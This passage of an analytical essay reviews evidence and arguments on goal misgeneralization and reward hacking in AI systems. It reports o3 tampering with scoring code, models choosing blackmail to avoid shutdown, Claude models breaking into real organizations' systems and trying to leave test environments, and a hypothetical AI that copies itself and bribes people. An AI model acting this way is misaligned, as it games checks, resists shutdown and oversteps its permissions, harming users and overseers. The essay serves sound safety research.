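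All ten samples fit both "ask at least one question, then answer" and "ask for whatever you need to know". Gopher picked up the task from its prompt, without any reward or any change to its parameters, so a faulty reward can't explain why it followed one rule rather than the other. The prompt also included a written instruction to give the value once the values of all the variables were known, but Gopher didn't apply this statement of the intended goal. This looks like a failure to detect the mismatch. A sceptic could fairly call it faulty pattern-matching and deny that Gopher had a goal at all, but on either reading a system can evidently ask a question without being uncertain about anything.

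The second case is harder to classify. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to be helpful, truthful and harmless, using the judgments of hired labelers. It still answered harmful questions in detail, such as how best to rob a grocery store. Shah and colleagues list its misgeneralized goal as being informative even when the information is harmful. But during training, OpenAI told the labelers to put helpfulness ahead of the other two aims, so a detailed answer may have earned a high rating. InstructGPT's developers guessed that some labelers would have rated such answers highly and others poorly.

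One way to decide is to ask whether the labelers would have rated a polite refusal above the detailed answer. If so, the reward was correct and the model misgeneralized. If not, the reward was misspecified. Nobody can settle this without those ratings, but the same question helps to sort later cases, in which researchers asked more capable models what they were doing.

### Cheating that a model disowns

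*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) provides clearer evidence about detection. METR, an organization that tests AI systems on software and research tasks, found several models exploiting the scoring code to get high scores, a behavior called reward hacking. In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program looked up the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated and interfered with the timing so that it seemed to finish almost instantly.

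METR caught o3 cheating in 0.7% of its runs on one large set of tasks, and in about 30% of its runs on another set, where the model could read the whole scoring function. On one task in the second set, o3 eventually cheated in every run. The true rates may be higher, since when METR compared its two detection methods on another model's runs, each missed some cases that the other found.

After o3 produced its plan for the graphics task, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user intended. Even a correct answer after the fact doesn't prove that the model considered the user's intention while planning.

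METR therefore also stated the intention in advance. In one task, it told o3 to solve the problem in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack. These instructions had almost no effect, and o3 still planned to cheat in most of the 20 runs with each one. When the prompt said the task would help scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs, although METR thinks it could probably tell that the scenario was contrived. People who attempted METR's tasks could earn more money by scoring higher, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way.

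The boat that circled for points had no concept of a race, so its failure could be attributed to ignorance. Ignorance doesn't explain o3's behavior on the tasks where it disowned its own plan. It could identify the mismatch between the plan and the intended goal, and the instructions explicitly ruled out cheating, but it carried on.

The cause was probably reward misspecification. METR's tests gave o3 no reward, so METR infers that the model learned to cheat during training, on similar tasks where cheating scored well. If so, the training reward was misspecified, because it favored cheating over honest attempts that scored lower. But METR did not observe that training. It also mentions that a model might treat its tests as games in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge.

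In a task about programming contests, models often wrongly assumed that the answers were available to them and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking because the habit may have come from training that rewarded it. These episodes are closer to the failures of small agents, such as when the keys-and-chests agent chased keys that were already in its inventory.

A model could also learn to pursue the reward itself. OpenAI's alignment research blog uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader is correct, a model that pursues this proxy gets as much reward as one that pursues the intended goal. If a later grader has a flaw, the model will exploit it, and the result will look like ordinary reward misspecification even though the original reward was correct. Such a model could still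 accurately represent that its designers wanted something else.

Reward hacking remains a problem in recent models. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn that penalizing reward hacking can teach a model to cheat in ways that a monitor misses. They instead confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. In small models, this also prevented some cheating that the monitors couldn't detect. The method doesn't rely on the model to recognize or reject its own cheating.

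### Narrow training with broad effects

Controlled experiments have shown that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can lead to other kinds, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model trained on insecure code showed many other kinds of harmful behavior. Other researchers have produced the effect with harmful advice and with artificial examples of reward hacking. Broad generalization can also help designers. In 2023, Kundu and colleagues trained a model on the single principle of doing what is best for humanity, and it showed a surprisingly wide range of desirable behavior.

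Anthropic describes a related experiment in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It deliberately trained a version of its model Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking. Researchers then gave the model a simulated security exercise that it could not complete honestly, and told it that exploiting an unrelated weakness would not count. The altered model attacked a simulated outside company in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

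The altered model had the information to detect the mismatch, because its instructions described this route as unintended. The original fault was in the reward, which the researchers had deliberately misspecified, so this is not goal misgeneralization in the strict sense. But the behavior spread well beyond the kind of cheating that had earned reward. A misspecified reward in one setting can therefore affect a language model's behavior in others where the designers' instructions are clear.

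What a model learns from training also depends on what it learned before. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a "model spec", a developer's description of how its model should behave, and then gave them identical training in good behavior. Models that had learned from different specs could end up with different values. Evidently the later examples were compatible with more than one set of values, and the earlier documents influenced which one the model adopted, much as early goals shaped later ones in Brown and Young's maze agents.

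### Training on choices and training on reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe language models that recognized a problem and went ahead anyway. The models faced fictional dilemmas in which they acted as autonomous assistants with a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer about an affair. Models that chose blackmail typically wrote that the act was an ethical gray area and could count as blackmail, then argued that their assigned mission was important enough to justify it.

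Kutasov and colleagues considered whether flawed rewards had caused this, but concluded that a gap in training was largely responsible. Nearly all the training meant to make Claude 4 models harmless had used ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools. They think that in an unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including stories about badly behaved AIs. In another test, the model misbehaved more often when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude.

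Anthropic's case is closer to goal misgeneralization than METR's. The training conversations taught the model acceptable behavior in conversations, just as the original CoinRun levels taught the agent to reach coins at the right-hand end. Reinforcement learning also reduced the misbehavior in Anthropic's experiments, which is further evidence against blaming the rewards. The diagnosis is still uncertain, because the model that Anthropic used to predict human preferences performed poorly on these dilemmas, so the reward might have been wrong if training had included them.

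The researchers then tried several ways of correcting the behavior. They measured its average rate across three tests in which the model could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The amounts of training text are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good choices in similar dilemmas (30 million tokens) | 15% |
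| Good choices with ethical reasoning (about 30 million tokens) | 3% |
| The same, with more examples (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas of their own (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

The second row is surprising because every training example showed an assistant turning down an opportunity very similar to those in the test. Adding the assistant's ethical reasons made a much larger difference. The advice data worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas with less than 1/28 as much text, even though in those conversations a person faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since the rate of misbehavior rose to 19% when the researchers skipped a step in which a model rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

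In separate automated audits, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior, while training on the advice data gave the best overall result. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had trained on dilemmas resembling the test and almost never chose blackmail. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than later models that had not trained on such dilemmas.

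Giving reasons may help because an example of a good choice is ambiguous. Turning down blackmail in one story is consistent with both a general objection to coercion and a habit of being careful in similar stories. An explanation makes a model more likely to learn the general objection, much as moving the coin in some CoinRun training levels made agents more likely to learn to pursue the coin.

After training on the advice data, one model considered five possible responses to its shutdown in the blackmail scenario. It rejected blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethical principles and judged that it should comply, even though shutdown would prevent it from pursuing its assigned goal. Müller and Cannon expect this sort of reflection from a general intelligence. But the same model could already recognize blackmail and describe it as ethically doubtful before the extra training. Three million tokens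 of advice are unlikely to have made it much more intelligent, so the comparison supports the distinction between being able to reconsider a goal and being motivated to change it.

Kutasov and colleagues don't expect the method to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. Lindsey (2026) gives a less encouraging general assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*, saying that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

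### Discounting evidence of a mistake

A model can also miss a mismatch because it interprets the evidence in a way that lets it continue. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during security exercises. A fourth incident came to light later. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

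Two of the models repeatedly wrote that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, its researchers had concluded that they had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs, and that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. To test whether it could have recognized its real situation, the researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the preceding events. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said the system was real after only about 1% of its actions.

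The researchers also replayed one decision many times with altered evidence. When they strengthened the evidence that the target was real, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, roughly as often as before. An unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from following its original plan, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

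The incident therefore falls between a failure to detect and a failure to revise. The model could detect the mismatch, but its commitment to the task seems to have affected how it read the evidence, and raising its doubts did little to change its behavior. Its answers also varied with the audience: it acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions, and in 27% when the researchers described its answer as a private note. Analysis of the network's internal activity weakly suggested doubts that the model had not expressed, but the researchers don't consider this evidence decisive.

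Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had almost the same name as the fictional target. In replays of key moments, its reasoning addressed permission only 1.5% of the time. The model mainly failed to notice that it lacked permission, even though it had the relevant knowledge. When the researchers asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model acknowledged every time that it had none.

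It is unclear whether the rewards or the generalization was at fault. Much of the models' training took place in simulations, where the belief that nothing was real was correct. Finishing a task by any means there harms no outsider, so training may not have distinguished finishing the task from finishing it without harming anyone, which is the structure of goal misgeneralization. But some training tasks were faulty and had no intended solution available. In a small fraction of these, Mythos 5 guessed passwords or fabricated data and wrote that this was acceptable because the website was only a simulation.

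If training rewarded such behavior, misspecified rewards were partly at fault. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking explains much of why some of its models try to leave a test environment more often than others. Biased reasoning, however, did not become more common as training went on, though one would expect it to if the rewards had encouraged it. The researchers found no single root cause.

The incidents are weak evidence of how often such failures occur. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no other case of similar severity, but most of the models in those transcripts presumably had no opportunity to do the same thing. Such failures don't always require a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions online during a test by the UK AI Security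 Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

### Models that stopped

The same investigation found models that tried to give up, changed course or admitted that their reasoning was wrong. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It recognized that the task was impossible and tried to end it, but the command failed because of another configuration error. It tried seven more times. It started searching elsewhere only after its first attempt to end the task failed, and it eventually broke into an outsider's system. A working command might have prevented the incident.

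The researchers tested this idea on an internal research model from one of the other incidents. They added an instruction saying that it could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. In replays that started shortly after its target disappeared, the model gave up within four turns every time. In replays that started later, after it had reasoned about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. So the model did not pursue the task regardless of circumstances, and it stopped more readily before it had produced reasons to continue.

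During the actual incident, this model had stopped its attack when it recognized the name of a real company. This was partly luck, since it backed off in only 5.5% of replays from that point. But it never backed off when the researchers replaced the name with a fictitious one, and always did when they added a statement to its reasoning that the situation was real. Recognizing the mismatch therefore made a difference, provided the model reached a firm conclusion.

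When the researchers suggested that the model's reading of the evidence was biased, it conceded at least part of the point every time. In 28% of its answers, it concluded that the environment was real after all.

Opus 4.7 generally complied once it was clearly told what people did and did not allow, but evidence that the business was real made little difference. The model took some action against the real company's website in about 69% of replays, and in 67% with such evidence. A notice on the site saying that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, and nearly all the remaining actions only read information. A firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero.

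Mythos 5 responded to such statements too, but the effect faded quickly. The researchers inserted a reminder to deal only with the systems named in its task, and varied how many turns the model took before the action they were testing.

| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

An instruction can lead these models to stop, so they seem to give some weight to their own target and some to what people want. But a fixed weighting would not explain why the same reminder lost more than half its effect within three turns. How a model responds to a correction seems to depend on what it has recently been doing, as well as on anything one could call its values.

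Newer models did better. In a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In a second group of tests, which required a model to get past the boundary of its test environment, Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The two newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

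Greater capability doesn't explain this pattern. Mythos 5 did worse in the first exercise than several older and less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which took a severely harmful action in 21% of runs. Mythos 5.1, the most capable model in the comparison, did much better than Mythos 5 but still worse than Opus 4.6. The models differ in their training, so these results can't isolate the effect of intelligence, but they give no sign that more capable models reliably correct themselves.

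There is better evidence that training has an effect. Anthropic had prepared some training tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, where the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. It left them out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly out of concern that they made the model lazy. Researchers later took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it further on a wider set of such tasks. The copy's median score for biased reasoning fell from 6 to 2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4 for the released model. Both versions started from the same network, so the difference in how they handled evidence came from what their later training rewarded.

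Researchers designed most of these tests to provoke bad behavior, so the tests are a poor guide to how language models usually act. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub 2025), Evan Hubinger, who had proposed the original maze experiment, judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned. He said he would probably choose the values Claude 3 Opus would reach after ideal reflection over those an average person would reach, but that it was a close call. This is an informed opinion from before the 2026 incidents, and he remained very worried about future systems.

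It may become harder to tell whether a model has noticed a mismatch. METR could read o3's plans to cheat because the model wrote them out, and its written reasoning contained much the same explanations as its output. Lindsey reports that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a model like this pursued an unintended goal, its written reasoning might not show whether it had missed the mismatch or noticed it and carried on. Researchers would have to examine the network's internal activity, where the evidence from Mythos 5 was inconclusive.

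## Published arguments for and against extrapolating

Writers on AI safety disagree about how far the CoinRun result extends. *Institutional AI* uses it in an argument about artificial general intelligence, while *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists it as demonstrated in narrow systems, with its extension to language models contested. In their introduction, Langosco and colleagues warned that if complex tasks offer many proxies for the reward, it may be very hard to predict what advanced systems will pursue, and that a system with the wrong objective might stop its operators from shutting it down. Their experiments did not test these claims. Other writers have tried to argue for them, some while hardly using the experiments.

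### From features of current failures to harder ones

In *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, Dung (2023) asked what existing failures have in common and whether they would get worse in more capable systems. One case was ChatGPT, which at the time sometimes stated falsehoods with confidence (it insisted that 47 was larger than 64) or wrote offensive text. The other was the boat that circled for points. Dung argued that neither system simply lacked skill. Racing is easier than finding the highest-scoring circular route, so a weaker agent might have missed that route and raced properly. Small changes to a prompt often improved ChatGPT's answers, which suggests it already had the knowledge to do better.

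Dung drew five lessons from the two cases:

1. Misalignment is hard to predict and sometimes hard to detect.
2. It is hard to remedy.
3. It does not depend on a particular design or training method.
4. It tends to make a system less useful.
5. Some degree of it is the default result of machine learning.

Dung expects greater capability to make several of these problems worse. People will struggle to tell whether a system that reasons about science better than they do is adding to knowledge or making things up. Such a system will also be better at finding gaps between its reward and what its designers wanted. A system that understands its own situation might resist correction, or behave well only until it is powerful enough that it no longer needs to.

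Dung also gives two reasons for hope. Developers have less incentive to deploy a misaligned system if it is less useful, and a more capable model might generalize better from the feedback it received. The second reason bears directly on goal misgeneralization. Dung points out that human raters would have marked down many of ChatGPT's bad answers if they had come up in training. The feedback would have been correct, but the model failed to extend it to new prompts, much as the CoinRun agent failed with relocated coins. Dung thinks more capability could reduce this part of ChatGPT's misbehavior. The prediction that alignment will get harder depends more on reward hacking, and Dung acknowledges mostly setting goal misgeneralization aside.

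A peer reviewer of Dung's paper raised Müller and Cannon's objection that a general intelligence could recognize an inappropriate final goal and revise it. In a footnote, Dung broadly accepts Häggström's answer to this objection but does not claim to settle the matter. The argument from current cases therefore assumes that a general system would keep its goal, an assumption the cases themselves do not support.

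### From trainable rewards to independent goals

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Dung argues that developers can train an AI system to excel at maximizing almost any reward function, as long as the reward is not too rare. Even a large model capable of sophisticated processing can learn to maximize something as simple as a game score. Dung treats the reward function as the system's final goal and its skill at earning reward as its intelligence. If that is right, goals and intelligence are independent in current AI, much as the orthogonality thesis claims.

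CoinRun contradicts the assumption that the reward determines the agent's goal, and Dung's own account of goals leads to the same conclusion. On that account, a system has a goal if attributing the goal to it helps predict its behavior. Once the coin moves, the agent behaves as "move right" predicts rather than as "get the coin" predicts.

Much of the argument holds without the assumption. Developers can still train a skilled agent with almost any reward, and they still cannot infer its goal from its skill, since CoinRun agents with the same design and reward learned different goals. But it no longer follows that developers can give a system any goal by choosing its reward. An agent like this also cannot acquire just any goal by accident, because the goal must be one that earned high reward in training. The original levels could produce an agent that runs right or one that seeks coins, but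 not one that prefers to stay at the start.

Dung leaves open whether the argument applies to general intelligence. Perhaps only some rewards can teach a system to solve a wide range of real-world problems, in which case broad ability would put some limits on a system's goals. A reward for reaching coins, for example, gives an agent no reason to learn chemistry. Dung is also unsure how far the argument extends beyond reinforcement learning, because the final goal of a system trained in another way is harder to identify.

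### An intended system and a deceptive one

Shah and colleagues extrapolate to general systems using a thought experiment in which an intended system and a deceptive one behave identically in training. In an article for a wider audience, they conclude that training could produce either system, even with a correct reward.

Moving right led the CoinRun agent to the coin because of how the researchers had built the levels. The deceptive system instead behaves well because it knows that people may otherwise shut it down. Almost any goal would give it a reason to avoid being shut down, so its goal need not resemble the intended one. The limit that training places on the CoinRun agent's targets would therefore not apply to it.

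To illustrate how such a system might acquire its goal, Shah and colleagues tell a story about an AI that writes software. People compare the code changes it proposes and merge the good ones. The AI acquires the goal of getting people to click the "merge" button. At first, writing useful code is the best way to get clicks. But the AI reads the internet and learns that it is a neural network whose operators will shut it down if it does anything catastrophic. It then finds a better plan, which is to hack into other computers, run copies of itself on them, steal billions of dollars and bribe people to click. Shah and colleagues consider the story quite implausible as written, but they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

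In the story, the AI first acquires a proxy, and its growing understanding then helps it pursue that proxy. This sequence is coherent, but the story gives no reason to think it likely. Shah and colleagues expect that, in practice, the inductive biases of a network and its training will make either the intended goal or the misgeneralized one much more likely than the other. They acknowledge that the idea of goal misgeneralization cannot be used to predict which.

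Critics are half right about the deceptive system, because it has detected that its goal differs from the intended one. Shah and colleagues point out that such a system must have information that its behavior is not what its designers want, or it would have no reason to deceive them. Researchers might find this information, and so catch the system, by examining the network or by training other models to expose flaws in its actions. They could not do the same with the CoinRun agent, which has no information about what anyone wants.

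### How researchers found the examples

Rohin Shah, the DeepMind study's first author, later described from memory how much work some of its examples had taken. For Monster Gridworld, the team wanted from the beginning to have an agent keep collecting shields after it had stopped needing them. In an early version, the agent ran away from the monsters instead of picking up shields, so the team made the monsters faster. In another, it seemed to move somewhat randomly, perhaps because apples and shields were so close together that planning a route helped little. Tree Gridworld was originally going to have shields too, but the team eventually left them out because they could not find an algorithm that learned to collect them when training never restarted.

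The arithmetic prompt for Gopher worked immediately, but other ideas produced no result clear enough to publish. The team suspected that a language model summarizing news articles might learn that stating real-world facts is important, and would then invent some when it summarized essays that had none. The model did sometimes make up facts, but its behavior was strange in general and did not look like competent pursuit of a wrong goal.

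The published examples prove that goal misgeneralization is possible, but it would be a mistake to infer from them how often it happens. If researchers try 20 set-ups and publish only the five that clearly produce misgeneralization, readers will see it in five out of five, when the true rate was one in four. Even that rate would apply only to set-ups designed to produce misgeneralization.

A reader suggested to Shah that systems in strange circumstances can misgeneralize while keeping a surprising amount of competence, but that this isn't what usually happens. Shah agreed about the systems of the time, which were not very general or competent, and expected the conclusion to stop holding as they became more so. Thorstad expects broader training to make misgeneralization less likely, which sounds like the opposite prediction. But both could be right, because the chance of goal misgeneralization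 in an unfamiliar situation is

chance of going wrong × chance of staying competent while going wrong.

In a hypothetical example, a system goes wrong in 20% of unfamiliar situations and stays competent in 5% of those cases, so goal misgeneralization occurs in 1% of unfamiliar situations. A more general successor might go wrong in only 5% of them but stay competent in 80% of those cases, which gives 4%. Goal misgeneralization would then be four times more common even though failures overall were four times rarer. To get real figures, researchers would need to study how goal misgeneralization changes as systems get larger, as Shah and colleagues called for.

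### Two reviews of the evidence

Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) called the evidence that misaligned AI will seek power "concerning but inconclusive." The review found strong evidence that systems exploit misspecified rewards. It found the evidence for goal misgeneralization more speculative because the examples were few, open to interpretation and not harmful in themselves.

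Hadshar drew on published research, a new database of examples and interviews with six AI researchers. All six worked on existential risk and none was a skeptic, so Hadshar's cautious verdict is unlikely to reflect hostility to the idea. Several said experiments were only a small part of why they were concerned. Victoria Krakovna, who worked on the DeepMind study, tentatively weighted theoretical arguments at 60% and empirical examples at 40%.

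Hadshar called the evidence weak for several reasons. All the examples were demonstrations, not failures of deployed products, and the training and test conditions sometimes differed in crude ways. Researchers could see only what a system did, so they could not tell which goal it had learned, if any. In realistic settings, a wrong goal may also ruin a system's performance. The skin cancer classifier that relied on rulers, for example, would do badly on more varied photographs, and developers are unlikely to deploy a system that has clearly learned the wrong thing.

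Some of these reasons are weaker now. Mini and colleagues changed where a maze agent went by altering its internal representation of the cheese, so behavior is no longer the only evidence of a network's goals. Language models have since broken into outside organizations' systems. Misgeneralized goals may partly explain this, but so may faulty rewards.

Hadshar offers two explanations for the weak evidence. Goal misgeneralization may never become harmful in AI systems, or it may become harmful only once they are more goal-directed than the systems of 2023 or can reason more abstractly. Jacob Hilton, one of the interviewees, discussed the story of an AI that is trained to fetch coffee and concludes that it must take over the world to do so. Hilton called this an error at a very high level of abstraction. Researchers had never observed such an error, but Hilton would not have expected them to,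 because no AI could yet reason at that level.

Three years later, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a more formal method in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to people losing control of AI. Three authors independently rated whether each study measured the property it was meant to measure, covered all of its important aspects and gave results that would hold outside the experiment, and they settled disagreements by majority vote. The paper describes goal misgeneralization as "weakly plausible," and no study of any property rated highly for applying to the real world.

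"Weakly plausible" means that some evidence supports the risk but has significant limitations, not that the risk is improbable. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favored striking positive results, yet they still rated the evidence no higher. But they suggest that nobody may be able to run a highly realistic test of the most dangerous properties responsibly. The rating could then stay low even if the danger were real. The assessment covers only models released up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the incidents of 2026.

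### Which present systems resemble future ones

Language models are much more general than maze agents, and Thorstad considers them the better guide. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was by then far from the best, whether it would collect keys without opening chests. GPT-4o answered that this would be counterproductive because the game rewarded opened chests. Thorstad concludes that a system trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge is unlikely to repeat the small agent's mistake.

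The answer shows that GPT-4o could identify the intended goal, which the keys-and-chests agent could not. But a model that can state the intended goal of a game might still hoard after training that rewarded hoarding. METR found that o3 could recognize that a plan to cheat went against the user's intention, but still made such plans when users had told it not to cheat.

Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that today's language models are a poor guide to future AI because of how they acquire their abilities. When a model learns from human text that a certain letter comes next, it also becomes more likely to write that letter itself, so it directly copies what it observes people doing. People, by contrast, imitate others only when they want to. Byrnes thinks language models behave fairly well because they pick up human habits and desires along with human abilities.

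To show how much this imitation contributes, Byrnes guesses how likely a model is to answer a difficult math problem correctly at each stage of training.

| Stage | Probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Before training | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After learning to predict text | 0.1% |
| After reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | 1% |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 30% |

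With these numbers, learning to predict text multiplies the probability by 10⁴⁷, and all later training multiplies it by 300. On a logarithmic scale, about 95% of the improvement comes from predicting text. Reinforcement learning then mostly selects among kinds of behavior the model has already learned.

Byrnes expects a future kind of AI that works more like a human brain and gets all of its competence from reinforcement learning. If it saw one person help another, it would learn what people do and what results, but it would not come to want to help. Unless its reward function made kindness attractive in itself, it would treat people like any other mechanism in its surroundings. On this view, good behavior in language models is little evidence that later systems will behave well, and small reinforcement-learning agents resemble those systems more than language models do in how they acquire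 goals.

Byrnes considers goal misgeneralization less important in an AI that never stops learning, because the reward would keep correcting the AI after each action. Byrnes worries most about a reward function that fails to express what its programmers meant, and CoinRun is not good evidence for that problem.

Byrnes makes two exceptions. Some actions are irreversible, such as building another AI or editing one's own reward function, so a correction afterward comes too late. Shah and colleagues' tree-chopping agent did something similar on a small scale when it prevented trees from regrowing. An AI might also avoid an experience because it would change what the AI wants, as people avoid a drug for fear of becoming addicted. For example, an agent that foresaw that collecting coins would make it value them might avoid coins, and its intelligence would then help preserve a mistaken goal.

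Byrnes's argument depends on a forecast about an algorithm that nobody has invented. Its contrast with language models is also a matter of degree, since Byrnes allows that they would deserve more concern if reinforcement learning supplied a larger share of their abilities. Learning by imitation can still lead to goal misgeneralization, as when Gopher picked up the wrong rule from ten sample dialogues without any reinforcement learning.

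### Why the result favors neither side

The CoinRun result cannot do much to settle whether a general system would correct a mistaken goal, and Bayes' rule shows why. Let C be the hypothesis that general systems correct such goals, and K the hypothesis that they keep them. After an experiment, the odds of K against C are

odds before the experiment × P(result | K) / P(result | C).

The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the result is under each hypothesis. The CoinRun agent is not a general system, so someone who believes C should expect it to run past the coin about as confidently as someone who believes K. If both give this a probability of 90%, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. If the probability is 95% under K and 90% under C, the ratio is about 1.06, and a person who started with even odds would give K a probability of about 51%.

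More experiments of the same kind would add little, because ten CoinRun agents are not independent evidence about general systems. Whatever connects K to the first agent's behavior would also connect it to the other nine, so most of the information comes from the first. Ten independent results with this ratio would raise the probability of K to about 63%, but ten CoinRun results would raise it by less.

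The same result is strong evidence against the claim that a correct reward guarantees a correct goal. If the claim were true, the agent could run past the coin only because of a mistake in the experiment, such as an error in the reward code. Suppose the chance of seeing the result is 1% if the guarantee holds, through such a mistake, and 50% if it doesn't. Someone who was 90% confident in the guarantee should then drop to about 15%. Repetition does help here. Shah and colleagues found the same failure with a different training algorithm, which makes it less likely that a mistake in the original experiment explains the result.

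To distinguish C from K, researchers need to observe a system that is general enough to reflect on its goals and knows what its designers intended. Suppose that such a system has an 80% chance of keeping its own target under K and a 20% chance under C. Observing one system keep its own target would then favor K by 4 to 1. Language models come closest to meeting these conditions. A defender of C can reply that they are still not general enough, which would bring the ratio back towards 1, but could not then cite a language model's good behavior as support for C, because the same reply would apply.
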